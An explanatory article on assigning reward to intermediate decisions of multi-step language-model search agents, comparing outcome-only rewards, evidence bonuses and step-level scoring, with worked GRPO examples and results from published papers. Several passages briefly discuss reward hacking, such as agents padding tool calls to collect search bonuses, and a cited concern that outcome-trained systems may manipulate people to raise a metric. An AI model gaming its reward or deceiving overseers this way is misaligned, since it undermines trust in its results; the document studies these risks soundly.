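# Assigning reward to the intermediate decisions of multi-step LLM agents

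## What the agent decides, and how training rewards it

A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task in several steps, calling outside tools such as a search engine and reading their output before continuing. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the same task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and the text of low-scoring ones less likely. One attempt may contain a dozen decisions, some sound and some poor, but the score usually depends only on the final answer, so it does not show which decisions were sound. Credit assignment means working out how much each decision contributed to the result.

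Much of the research concerns search agents, which answer factual questions using a search engine. They are convenient to study because a program can check a short factual answer and can also check whether that answer appeared anywhere in the search results.

### One question, step by step

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an early recipe for training search agents on the final answer alone, includes the transcript of one attempt. The agent has to name the city and state where the singer behind a women's perfume called Curious was born. This is a two-hop question because the agent has to identify the singer before it can look up the birthplace. The gold answer (the reference answer that a program compares with the agent's) is McComb, Mississippi.

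The agent first decides whether to search at all. A comparison model that Jin and colleagues had trained without a search engine answered from memory that the singer was Beyoncé, and so gave Houston as the birthplace. The search agent wrote that it needed to find out, and searched for "Curious fragrance information". The wording of a query greatly affects the results. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent attempting a similar question, about the castle in the birthplace of the performer of *The Speckless Sky*. The agent began its first query with the entire question and got back articles on unrelated castles, the top one about a ruined mansion near Santa Barbara.

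The agent next had to read the passage on Curious, which covers the scent's ingredients, sales and an award, and pick out the name Britney Spears. It then faced a sufficiency check, the decision whether it had enough evidence to answer or needed another search. It did not yet have her birthplace, so it searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and received a biographical passage that gives McComb, Mississippi, for Spears and London for a grandmother.

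The agent now had everything it needed, but it searched a third time, for "McComb, Mississippi location", read an encyclopedia article about the town, and then answered correctly. Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as self-verification. It could just as well be over-search, which means searching for something the agent already knows or has found. The agent wrote that it still had to find out which city and state this was, which suggests over-search. The opposite fault, under-search, is answering without a search that the question needed.

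The last decision is synthesis, extracting what matters from the retrieved text and combining it into an answer. This took little effort for the perfume question, but it can go wrong even on questions that look trivial. When asked the colour of the cue ball in pool, Liu and colleagues' agent retrieved passages that mention white cue balls but answered "red", which in those passages is the colour of other balls and of the spots on one special cue ball.

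*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu et al., 2025) sorts a search agent's decisions into whether and when to search, how to phrase the query, and how to use the results. Checking whether the agent has enough evidence belongs in the first group, though it depends on having read the evidence properly.

The model writes until it produces a marker that closes either a search query or a final answer. After a query, the surrounding program runs the search, adds the top three passages to the transcript and lets the model continue. A step, or turn, is one model output plus the tool response it triggers. Jin and colleagues allow four actions per attempt and Liu and colleagues allow five turns, and every search counts toward the limit. In the castle attempt, a passage mentioning Casa Loma, the right answer, arrived just as the agent reached the limit, so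 the attempt ended before it could write an answer.

### From a final answer to a training signal

A rollout is one complete attempt, from the question to the final answer. The model picks its words with some randomness, so repeated rollouts of the same question differ, and training can compare them as a group. The outcome reward is the score for the final answer alone.

*SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, set out the two usual ways of computing that score. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the agent answers "McComb" and the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi", exact match gives 0. F1 gives about 0.67, the harmonic mean of precision (1, because all of the agent's words appear in the reference answer) and recall (0.5,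 because they cover half of it). If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts.

When exact match sets the reward, a search agent's rollout may earn a 0 even though a person would accept its answer. On the *SQuAD* test, people scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of the mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential words.

Seven sets of questions recur in this literature. The first three are general questions, and the other four need more than one hop.

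- Natural Questions (NQ): questions that people typed into Google, such as which way the earth orbits the sun.
- TriviaQA: questions by trivia enthusiasts.
- PopQA: questions about people and works of very uneven fame, such as who wrote *A Theft*.
- HotpotQA: questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia articles.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA: multi-hop questions that its makers generated from Wikipedia and the fact database Wikidata.
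- MuSiQue: chains of two to four single-hop questions, including the one about the castle.
- Bamboogle: 125 hand-written two-hop questions, few enough that scores swing by several points from one training run to the next.

Jin and colleagues train on NQ and HotpotQA and test on all seven, and Liu and colleagues do the same.

A search agent's rollout also contains a lot of text from the search engine, which the agent did not write. If training treated this text as the agent's own output, it would push the model towards or away from the wording of Wikipedia articles, which the agent did not choose. The usual remedy is masking, which means that the update skips every token (a word or piece of a word) that came from a tool. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Jin and colleagues measured an average exact match across the seven benchmarks of 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without it. *R-Search*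 (2025) masks the retrieved documents but trains on the notes in which the model writes out the relevant evidence. The model writes these notes itself, so training on them can improve how it reads the documents.

What remains is to turn rewards into an instruction for each token. The instruction is a signed number, the advantage: positive makes the token more likely in future, negative makes it less likely. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), computes advantages with the help of a second model, of about the same size as the agent, that learns to predict the reward from each point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops this second model to save memory and computation and uses the rest of the group as the yardstick. For rollout i, with reward r_i:

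advantage_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token the model wrote in rollout i receives this same value. Two further terms keep the training steady. One removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update (20% in Jin and colleagues' runs), and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The original objective also averages over the tokens in each rollout, so each token in a short rollout has more weight in the update than each token in a long one.

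### A group of four rollouts

Suppose the agent attempts the Curious question four times. These attempts are invented, but Liu and colleagues sort real rollouts into the same four types and give examples of each.

Rollout A matches the transcript. It makes three searches, finds the evidence and gives the right answer. Rollout B also makes three searches and retrieves the passage with Spears's birthplace, but it picks out the wrong city in the article on McComb and answers "Jackson, Mississippi". Rollout C searches once, for perfumes by singers, gets a page about a different perfume and answers "Houston, Texas". Rollout D makes no searches and gives the right answer from what the model learned in its original training.

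| Rollout | Searches | Gold answer in the retrieved text? | Final answer | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | yes | right | 1 | +1 |
| B | 3 | yes | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| C | 1 | no | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0 | no | right, from memory | 1 | +1 |

Two of the four rewards are 1 and the other two are 0, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the population standard deviation (the square root of the average squared deviation) is also 0.5. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1 or −1. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, and the advantages are then about ±0.87. Liu and colleagues note that this only rescales the advantages by a positive factor, so their signs don't change.

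A and B are both evidence hits, meaning some retrieved text contains the gold answer. Only A gives a grounded answer, which is a correct answer that rests on evidence the agent retrieved. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, type D also covers rollouts that searched and missed. One of their agents looked up the direction of the earth's orbit, retrieved passages that didn't state it, and answered "counterclockwise" anyway. Such rollouts made up 2 to 3% of their training logs, so a group with one in four has a higher share than was typical.

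Each rollout's advantage applies to all of its decisions, regardless of their quality. B's first two queries may be identical to A's, yet training on A makes them more likely and training on B makes them less likely. A's needless third search gets the same +1 as the search that found McComb. D's decision not to search also gets +1, though the same habit would fail on any question whose answer the model has not memorised. The single advantage suits the whole rollout only in C, where both the search and the answer were poor. A separate score for finding evidence would favour B's queries, so the two signals would push the same text in opposite directions, which is called a reward conflict.

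The even split in this group is also a favourable case. If only one rollout in four had succeeded, the standard deviation would be about 0.43, and the lone success would receive +1.73 against −0.58 for each failure. If all four had succeeded or all had failed, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. The outcome reward provides no training signal in such a tied group, however much the rollouts' intermediate steps differed.

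Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if a model answers a question correctly with probability p, all G rollouts in a group receive the same reward (a tie) with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. With five rollouts, that is about 6% for a question the model gets right half the time and about 77% for one it gets right one time in twenty. They also prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of GRPO's update on a question scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so an evenly split group produces the largest update. Ties are common in practice. When Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the *Search-R1* recipe, about 75% of groups were tied by the end of training.

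### Credit assignment, and why long tasks make it harder

The problem is much older than language models. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 pointed out how many internal decisions lie behind any one success and asked how to divide the credit among them. Richard Sutton wrote his 1984 doctoral thesis on the version in which the decisions follow one another in time. Pignatelli and colleagues define the problem as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

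They illustrate the idea with a toy world in which the agent chooses between two moves at every step, but only its first move determines whether it reaches the reward. An agent that credits every move it made on the way to a reward will also learn to value the later moves, which come just before the reward but have no effect on whether the agent reaches it.

Classical reinforcement learning handles this with value functions, which estimate the reward to expect from a given situation. A move earns credit to the extent that it raises that estimate. PPO's second model is a value function, and GRPO removes it. *DeepSeekMath* makes this change partly to save memory and compute, and partly because such a model is hard to train to be accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one. Without the value function, GRPO with outcome rewards has no estimate of which parts of a rollout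 contributed to the result.

How much this matters depends on the length of the task. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models, a school-level mathematics problem takes one turn and 200 to 800 tokens. Web-browsing tasks take 10 to 30 turns. Repairing a fault in real software takes 20 to 100 turns or more, and can exceed 500,000 tokens. Only a few of those turns settle the outcome, but an outcome reward gives the same advantage to choosing a debugging strategy as to formatting a file. Zhang gives a rough estimate that the noise (variance) in the training update grows in proportion to the number of turns, but cautions that it can't be predicted from length alone, because it also depends on how the actions relate to one another and on the mix of rollouts. The search agents described above take only four or five turns, so their tasks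 are easy judged by length, and success on them doesn't show that a method will work on longer tasks.

Tools add noise because a web page may change between rollouts, a request may time out, and a program may behave differently on a second run. The same sensible action can therefore precede success in one rollout and failure in another. It is also difficult to go back to the middle of a rollout and try a different action, because the website or database may have changed since the agent first reached that point.

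There is also hidden state, meaning facts about the environment that affect the result but that the agent cannot see. A search agent sees three passages, not the whole collection. If a search for Spears's birthplace returns nothing useful, the transcript does not show whether the query was bad or the collection lacks the page. Liu and colleagues can test for this by sending the search engine queries built from the gold answer. This works well with short known answers and a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but is much harder on the open web or in a company's database. Zhang therefore distinguishes bad decisions from gaps in the available information and from exploratory steps that were worth taking even though they found nothing. An outcome reward treats all three alike, and with enough hidden state, it may be impossible to tell from the transcript whether a step helped or hurt.

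Researchers have taken three approaches to this problem, which differ in how they treat rollout B, with its good searches and wrong answer. The first rewards only the result. B's searches receive −1, but over many rollouts good searches should still receive more reward on average than bad ones because they lead to right answers more often. The second judges each decision directly, so B's searches get their own score for finding the passage on McComb, either from a fixed rule or from a process reward model (a model trained to score intermediate steps). The third infers each decision's credit from final results, for instance by restarting the agent many times from the point just after B's second search and counting how often it answers correctly.

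## The case for rewarding only the final answer

An agent rewarded only for its final answer will sometimes receive −1 for a good search, as in rollout B. Defenders of outcome rewards accept this, but argue that such errors average out over many rollouts, whereas errors from scoring each step do not.

A program can check a final answer, such as "McComb, Mississippi", against the gold answer with very little computation. A search query has no gold answer to compare it with. "Curious fragrance information" was a good query because the collection happened to contain a passage naming Britney Spears, but the same words might return nothing useful from another collection. Scoring the search therefore requires a measurable proxy for quality, such as whether the retrieved text contains the gold answer. That proxy would give this search no credit, even though it identified Spears, because the passage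 on her perfume does not give her birthplace.

Training also raises whatever the proxy measures, whether or not the answers improve. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a training method for long searches, warns that if every search earns a bonus, an agent can raise its reward just by making more calls. Penalising searches can also reduce accuracy. In *SAAS* (2026), a study of over-search, a fixed penalty on search calls sharply reduced the number of searches, but accuracy fell below that of an agent trained on the outcome alone, and training collapsed around step 250. The likely cause is that the agent skipped searches it needed. The right number of searches also changed during training, as the model became able to answer more questions unaided. However, *SAAS* also finds that pure outcome rewards cause severe over-search.

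The other half of the argument is that a good search is already rewarded when it leads to a right answer. Suppose an agent answers correctly 60% of the time when it has found the evidence and 10% of the time when it has not. Queries that find the evidence then receive an average reward of 0.6 and the others receive 0.1, so training favours the better queries even though nobody scored them directly. The outcome reward in its basic form gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of how to improve final accuracy, and more rollouts reduce the noise. A step reward may be less noisy, but if it measures the wrong thing, more rollouts will only improve the agent on that measure, without correcting the error.

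Rewarding only the final answer doesn't work unless the agent sometimes succeeds. An agent that almost never finds the evidence, or almost never uses it correctly, has too few successes to learn from.

### Search-R1

*Search-R1*, by Jin and colleagues, rewards the agent only when its final answer exactly matches the correct one. It has no format reward (a reward for putting queries and answers between the required markers) because the model already followed the format well. Jin and colleagues also chose not to train a second model to give rewards, both because of the extra computation and because language models are sensitive to the exact form of the reward in large training runs. The instructions explain how to search and allow any number of searches, but deliberately give no strategy. If the agent writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a message that the action was incorrect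 and lets the agent try again.

The best 7-billion-parameter (7B) agent had an average exact match of 0.431. Two models of the same size scored lower: one that received a single round of search results with the question (0.304) and one trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine (0.276). Among 3B models, the best search agent reached 0.336, against 0.270 with one round of results. The 7B agent also searched more often as training went on, although it received no reward for searching.

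A follow-up gives more direct evidence that an agent can learn from outcomes when to search. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7B model with search engines of different quality in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. With an engine that returned random passages, the agent soon stopped searching. With BM25, an older keyword-matching engine, it gradually searched more, apparently to make up for poor results. With a stronger engine that matches by meaning, it settled on a moderate number of searches. A fixed bonus for searching would have rewarded the first agent for continuing to query a useless engine.

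In the same study, training went poorly when successes were too rare. A 7B model specialised for reasoning rarely managed to call the search engine early in training, so it had few successful searches to learn from. Under PPO it learned slowly and reached an average of 0.344. Under GRPO its training collapsed and it scored 0.100, while a general-purpose model of the same size reached 0.420.

Builders often work around this by first training the agent to imitate good rollouts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, trained a 14B web-research agent with and without this stage. After 120 steps of reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, the agent that had first learned to search by imitation scored 10.0% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The agent that had skipped imitation scored 3.0% and repeated the same queries more often.

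### DeepSeek's objections to process reward models

Much of the enthusiasm for outcome rewards goes back to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning models. The first of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for using the required format, but none for sound reasoning. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

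DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels produced by models may not be good enough, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.
- A trained reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to score well without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model to prevent this costs more computation and complicates the whole process.

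DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search through possible solutions. In large-scale reinforcement learning, it judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation. It gave no figures for these attempts and said that its failure does not mean the approach cannot work.

These objections concern written reasoning and apply less well to search agents. A search has a clear beginning and end, so defining a step is easy. A fixed rule can check whether a passage contains the gold answer, so no trained reward model is needed. However, the rule may still not measure anything that matters for the answer.

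In addition to correctness, DeepSeek rewarded the final DeepSeek-R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. For general questions without a checkable answer, DeepSeek used reward models trained on preferences, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Those models did not score individual reasoning steps, so this is evidence against trained reward models in general rather than step-level rewards in particular.

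*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open-source project that trained reasoning models in a similar way, went further and dropped the format reward. In its preliminary experiments, complicated reward functions were unnecessary and left room for reward hacking.

### What builders of research agents reward

Research agents carry out longer investigations, often on the live web. Most recipes published in 2025 for training them stayed close to a pure outcome reward. *ReSearch* (2025) trained agents with GRPO and gave them no worked examples of reasoning steps. *DeepResearcher* (2025) used the F1 score of the final answer as the reward, or −1 if the format was wrong. *Open Data Synthesis for Deep Research* (2025) gave a reward of 1 if both the format and the answer were right, and 0 otherwise.

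Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) matters more for credit assignment because its tasks are much longer. The agent takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task and explores more than 200 web addresses. Moonshot AI trained it with outcome rewards to keep the preference constant while the training environment changed. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning. This shows that outcome rewards can work on tasks of this length, but Moonshot AI reports no comparison with step rewards, which might have worked better or needed less training.

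Its agent does not give every step the same reward, though. In a correct rollout of T steps, step i receives

reward_i = r × γ^(T − i)

where r is the outcome reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Moonshot AI does not give its value. If γ were 0.95, the first step of a correct three-step rollout would receive 0.90, and the first step of a correct ten-step rollout 0.63, so training would favour the shorter route. The formula depends only on a step's position and not on its quality. A needless search near the end earns more than the first query, even if the first query made the answer possible.

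Builders also have to decide how to check the answer. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared F1 with a language model's verdict as the reward. The verdict produced much better agents, even when the judging model was far weaker than the one used in the final evaluation. Long answers are harder to check. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a language model can reliably compare short answers with a reference, but that this does not carry over well to open-ended writing. *DeepResearcher* likewise says that long answers will probably need more sophisticated rewards.

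By 2026 several developers were rewarding more than the final answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that rewarding only the outcome does not penalize shortcuts or made-up claims. It gives rollouts an additional reward for thorough, well-supported reasoning, but only if their final answer is correct. The resulting agents consistently beat agents trained on the outcome alone across four benchmarks. In *LexiHorizon*, a language model grades the final answer on a five-level scale from 0 to 1, and the agent similarly receives a bonus for search effort only if the answer earned some reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, includes a reward that grows with the number of tool calls, up to six.

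*Chaining the Evidence* and *LexiHorizon* reward more than the outcome, but an agent cannot collect the bonus with a worthless answer. The two experiments below, by contrast, gave the bonus to rollouts that failed.

### Bonuses for finding evidence in failed rollouts

If outcome rewards already teach an agent to search well, an additional reward for finding evidence should make little difference. The follow-up by Jin and colleagues tested this on the *Search-R1* recipe. They first added a format reward, so their full scheme has two adjustable weights, f for format and e for evidence:

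| Final answer | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1 |
| right | wrong | 1 − f |
| wrong | right, and some retrieved passage contains the gold answer | f + e |
| wrong | right, but no retrieved passage contains it | f |
| wrong | wrong | 0 |

The format reward helped some models a great deal. Under PPO, it raised the average score of a 3B base model (one without prior training to follow instructions) from 0.303 to 0.389. Trained on the outcome alone, this model scored only 0.049 on MuSiQue and 0.088 on Bamboogle. That is about the same as a 3B model given one round of search results, which suggests that it had not learned to chain searches. With the format reward, it scored 0.150 and 0.323. Leaving the format reward out of *Search-R1* was therefore a mistake for this model.

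In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, adding the format reward raised the average in five of six comparisons with base models, but in only three of six with models already trained to follow instructions. These results are less uniform than their conclusion that the format reward consistently improves performance, especially for base models. They also tried values from 0.2 to 0.8 for f, the weight of the format reward, and found that a large value can make the model fit the format at the expense of the answer. When f is 0.6, for instance, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.6, while a right answer in the wrong format earns only 0.4.

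They then kept the best format weight for each model (0.2 for 3B and 0.4 for 7B) and added the evidence bonus. They tried bonuses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The smallest worked best, and these are its results:

| Base model and algorithm | Average exact match without the bonus | With a bonus of 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 | −0.049 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 | +0.003 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 | −0.015 |
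| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 | −0.010 |

The 3B model under PPO did worse on all seven benchmarks and lost more than half of the gain from the format reward. The other changes are small, and some may be due to chance, since Jin and colleagues report one score per setting with no measure of variation between runs. The results show no clear benefit, and larger bonuses made performance worse.

They explain this with the redundancy argument that the outcome reward already encourages searches that find relevant information, because those searches help produce right answers. They add that checking for the exact words of the gold answer may constrain the agent too much and pull it away from search strategies it would otherwise have learned. Their bonus also ignores partial progress, so an agent that identifies Britney Spears but never finds her birthplace earns nothing extra.

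Zhang and colleagues could reward partial progress because they had generated their training questions from linked Wikipedia entities and therefore knew which entities an agent needed to find. A small language model estimated what share of these entities appeared in the text the agent retrieved. If a rollout's final answer was wrong, its reward was this share multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 0.9, a failed rollout that found half the entities received 0.45.

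Their paper prints the formula as

reward = max(correctness + weight × share found, 1)

Taken literally, this function would give every rollout in these experiments a reward of exactly 1, and the agent would learn nothing. Zhang and colleagues write that it ensures that only a correct answer can get the highest score, so they evidently meant "min", which would act as a cap. With the weights they tested, a failed rollout can get at most 0.9, so the cap never takes effect.

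| Benchmark | No bonus | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 40.9 | 39.6 | 37.5 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. The agents trained without the bonus did best on all three benchmarks, though the differences on BrowseComp are small. During training, the average reward with a bonus weight of 0.9 was about 0.2 higher than without the bonus, but accuracy was not significantly different, so the bonus was going to many failed rollouts.

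One explanation Zhang and colleagues suggest is that their training questions were fairly easy, so the outcome reward was enough to teach most of the necessary skills. They had kept only questions that the agent answered correctly in 25% to 75% of attempts. At those success rates, Bay and Yearick's formula gives a tie in at most about 10% of groups of eight rollouts. The outcome reward therefore provided a signal for nearly every question, and the bonus had little to add.

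The other explanation, which matters more for credit assignment, is that Zhang and colleagues added the bonus to the reward for the whole rollout, so the step that found the entity received no clear credit. The four Curious rollouts show how this can happen. Under Jin and colleagues' settings for the 7B model, and assuming the right format throughout, A and D earn 1, B earns 0.5 and C earns 0.4. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.99 for A and D, −0.81 for B and −1.17 for C, so B's good searches are still discouraged, only slightly less than before.

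The effect is different when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose only one of five rollouts finds the evidence. It receives an advantage of +2 and the others receive −0.5 each, however small the bonus is, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The +2 applies to everything the model wrote in that rollout, so training reinforces the wrong answer along with the good search. This cannot explain the largest loss in Jin and colleagues' experiment, because that loss occurred under PPO, which does not compare rollouts within a group.

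The two experiments count against only one kind of reward, a bonus given to a failed rollout as a whole for retrieving evidence. They did not test rewards for the sufficiency check or for synthesis. They also gave correct rollouts no bonus for finding evidence, so a grounded answer like A's earned no more than D's answer from memory. This matters because *Search-R1* agents can lose grounding during training (see the section on reward conflicts). Both teams judged the bonus by final accuracy and did not report whether it made agents find evidence more often. The bonus may therefore have failed to improve the searches, or it may have improved them without improving the answers.

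Neither team tried giving credit only to the search that found the evidence while leaving the wrong answer with its negative advantage. The section on whether step rewards produce better agents describes a later experiment that compares credit for the whole rollout with credit for individual searches.

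## The case for judging each decision, and how searches are scored

Process supervision means scoring each step instead of the rollout as a whole. Its supporters expect agents to learn faster and be easier for people to oversee.

Early queries matter a great deal to a search agent. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, argue that an agent without feedback on each turn may never learn which of its queries led to right answers. Scoring each search could speed up learning because it can favour a good query the first time the agent writes it, even when every attempt in the group gets the same final reward.

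Step rewards would still matter for oversight even if they did nothing for accuracy. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, note that people have to understand a task to pick out good steps, so training on their judgments favours reasoning that people can follow. Training on results alone doesn't favour such reasoning, and it may produce a system that gets attractive results by deceptive means, such as subtly manipulating people to raise a metric. People have a better chance of noticing this when they can follow the steps. Uesato and colleagues worry most about errors that survive an easy check. A program that checks answers against a list of right ones will reject wrong answers, but it will pass an answer like rollout D's, which has no evidence behind it.

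How far this argument applies depends on who judges the steps. In all the search methods below, a program or another model scores the steps during training, so no person has to understand them. The scores help with oversight only to the extent that they match a careful person's judgment.

### Evidence from mathematics

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of step-level and outcome feedback on a language task, using grade-school word problems and a 70B model. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 labelled steps. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct, and another on outcomes alone to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right. At test time the solver generated 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward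 model picked one.

| Training of the solver | How one solution was picked | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | outcome-trained model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | outcome-trained model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
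| Imitation of human solutions | step-trained model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against the outcome-trained model | outcome-trained model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against the step-trained model | step-trained model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Imitating human solutions counts as process feedback here because it teaches every step. Compared with training on outcomes, it barely improved the final answers but greatly reduced faulty reasoning behind right answers. The reasoning figures are noisy because they are based on 200 solutions per model. The 12.4% in the third row could range from 2.1% if both raters had to object to 22.8% if one objection was enough.

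The last two rows weaken the case for paying for step labels. The reward model trained only on outcomes did as well as the one trained on human judgments of each step. Its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their dataset. A likely reason is that wrong arithmetic rarely produces the right number, so the final answer is good evidence of whether the steps were correct. It is weaker evidence for search agents, which can search badly and still answer from memory.

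Step labels did better on harder, competition-level problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues, compared three series of reward models trained on identical sets of 1 to 200 solutions per problem. In place of human labellers, a large reward model labelled every step for the first series and each whole solution for the second. The third used labels from a simple check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data.

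The size of their lead depends on which outcome baseline is fair. Labels from the large model worked noticeably better than labels from the answer check, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues prefer the stronger baseline but invite readers to decide for themselves. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports 78.2% accuracy for their process-supervised approach on the MATH benchmark. Their reward models chose among finished solutions and did not train the solver, so the result does not show that step rewards improve reinforcement learning.

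*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes avoiding the cost of human step labels by training a model to judge whole solutions and rewarding it only for correct verdicts. The model became better at checking individual steps as a by-product, in line with what Uesato and colleagues had seen.

### Scoring searches by rule

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that whether a single action is correct is less clear-cut for agents than in mathematics. It warns that using a trained model to judge steps makes rewards opaque and open to gaming again, problems that checkable outcome rewards had removed, and recommends checking steps with a program instead.

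Wei and colleagues did this for an agent that searches once and then answers. The search earns 0.2 if the call runs properly and 0.5 if the returned text contains the gold answer. The final answer earns up to 1 for an exact match, and correct formatting earns up to 0.2. Their method, MT-GRPO, compares the search rewards within the group separately from the outcome rewards:

advantage of the search = search advantage + α × outcome advantage

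advantage of the answer = outcome advantage

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and four rollouts each make one search, differing only in whether the search finds the gold answer and whether the final answer is right.

| Rollout | Search advantage | Outcome advantage | Total for the search | Total for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds it, answers correctly | +1 | +1 | +1.5 | +1 |
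| B: finds it, answers wrongly | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| C: misses it, answers wrongly | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| D: misses it, answers from memory | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |

B's search now becomes more likely and B's answer less likely, which neither earlier bonus experiment could do. If α were 1, B's search would get zero.

Wei and colleagues trained a 7B model on TriviaQA in this way and reached an exact-match score of 0.501. Merging the same rewards into one score for the whole rollout gave 0.335. Rewarding only the outcome gave 0, because the agent stopped using the search tool. That result is weak evidence about outcome rewards in general, since the *Search-R1* recipe trains models of this size without such a collapse.

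The MT-GRPO agent earned 0.393 of the possible 0.5 for finding the answer text, and the agent trained with merged rewards earned 0.372, so their searches succeeded about 79% and 74% of the time. That difference is far too small to explain MT-GRPO's 17-point gain in exact match. Most of the gain probably came from the answering step, because a wrong answer no longer received credit for the search before it.

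The number of rollouts MT-GRPO needs grows exponentially with the number of turns. It draws a fresh group of samples at every turn except the last, so a task with K turns and groups of size G needs G^(K−1) rollouts. With five turns and groups of five, that is 625 rollouts per question. Every rollout must also have the same number of turns, although some questions need one search and others need four.

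Wei and colleagues therefore built MT-PPO, which uses PPO's value model and takes its turn rewards from a language-model judge. They report more stable training, faster convergence and the most accurate answers among the methods they compared. *Turn-PPO* (2025) argues that turn-level methods such as MT-GRPO are not fully general and often need their turn weights tuned by hand. In *PiCA*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) report that MT-PPO averaged 0.295 with a 7B model, against 0.385 for *Search-R1*, so the method's success evidently depends a good deal on the setup.

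StepSearch, a training method from 2025, uses a reference document for each hop, so the first search of a two-hop question can earn credit too. After every search, a program measures how closely the retrieved documents resemble each reference document, counting shared words and giving rare words more weight. If c_i is the best match to reference document i in this search and m_i is the best match in earlier searches, then

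gain = average over the reference documents of max(c_i − m_i, 0)

penalty = share of the retrieved documents that an earlier search had already returned

step reward = gain − penalty

PPO adds this reward at the end of each search. The scoring needs no judge model, so it is cheap once the reference documents exist. StepSearch takes them from MuSiQue, whose questions come already broken into single hops, and uses GPT-4o to write model queries for a further reward based on wording. Most real questions come with no such documents. (The evidence-coverage rewards in the section on whether step rewards produce better agents have a similar requirement.)

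It is unclear how much each part of the formula helps. Without the penalty, a 7B agent's average exact match fell from 0.362 to 0.315. But a 3B agent trained with the gain alone did about as well as one trained with the full method (0.298 against 0.294).

### Asking a judge model

A language model can judge a search without reference documents. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, introduce a framework called RAG-Gym that works this way. They ran an untrained agent on 1,000 questions and kept the rollouts that ended in a right answer. At each point in these rollouts, they sampled several possible next actions and asked GPT-4o to rank them by three criteria:

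- Sufficiency: if the evidence is already enough, answering beats another search.
- Utility: a query should be precise and relevant to the question.
- Non-redundancy: a query should bring in something new.

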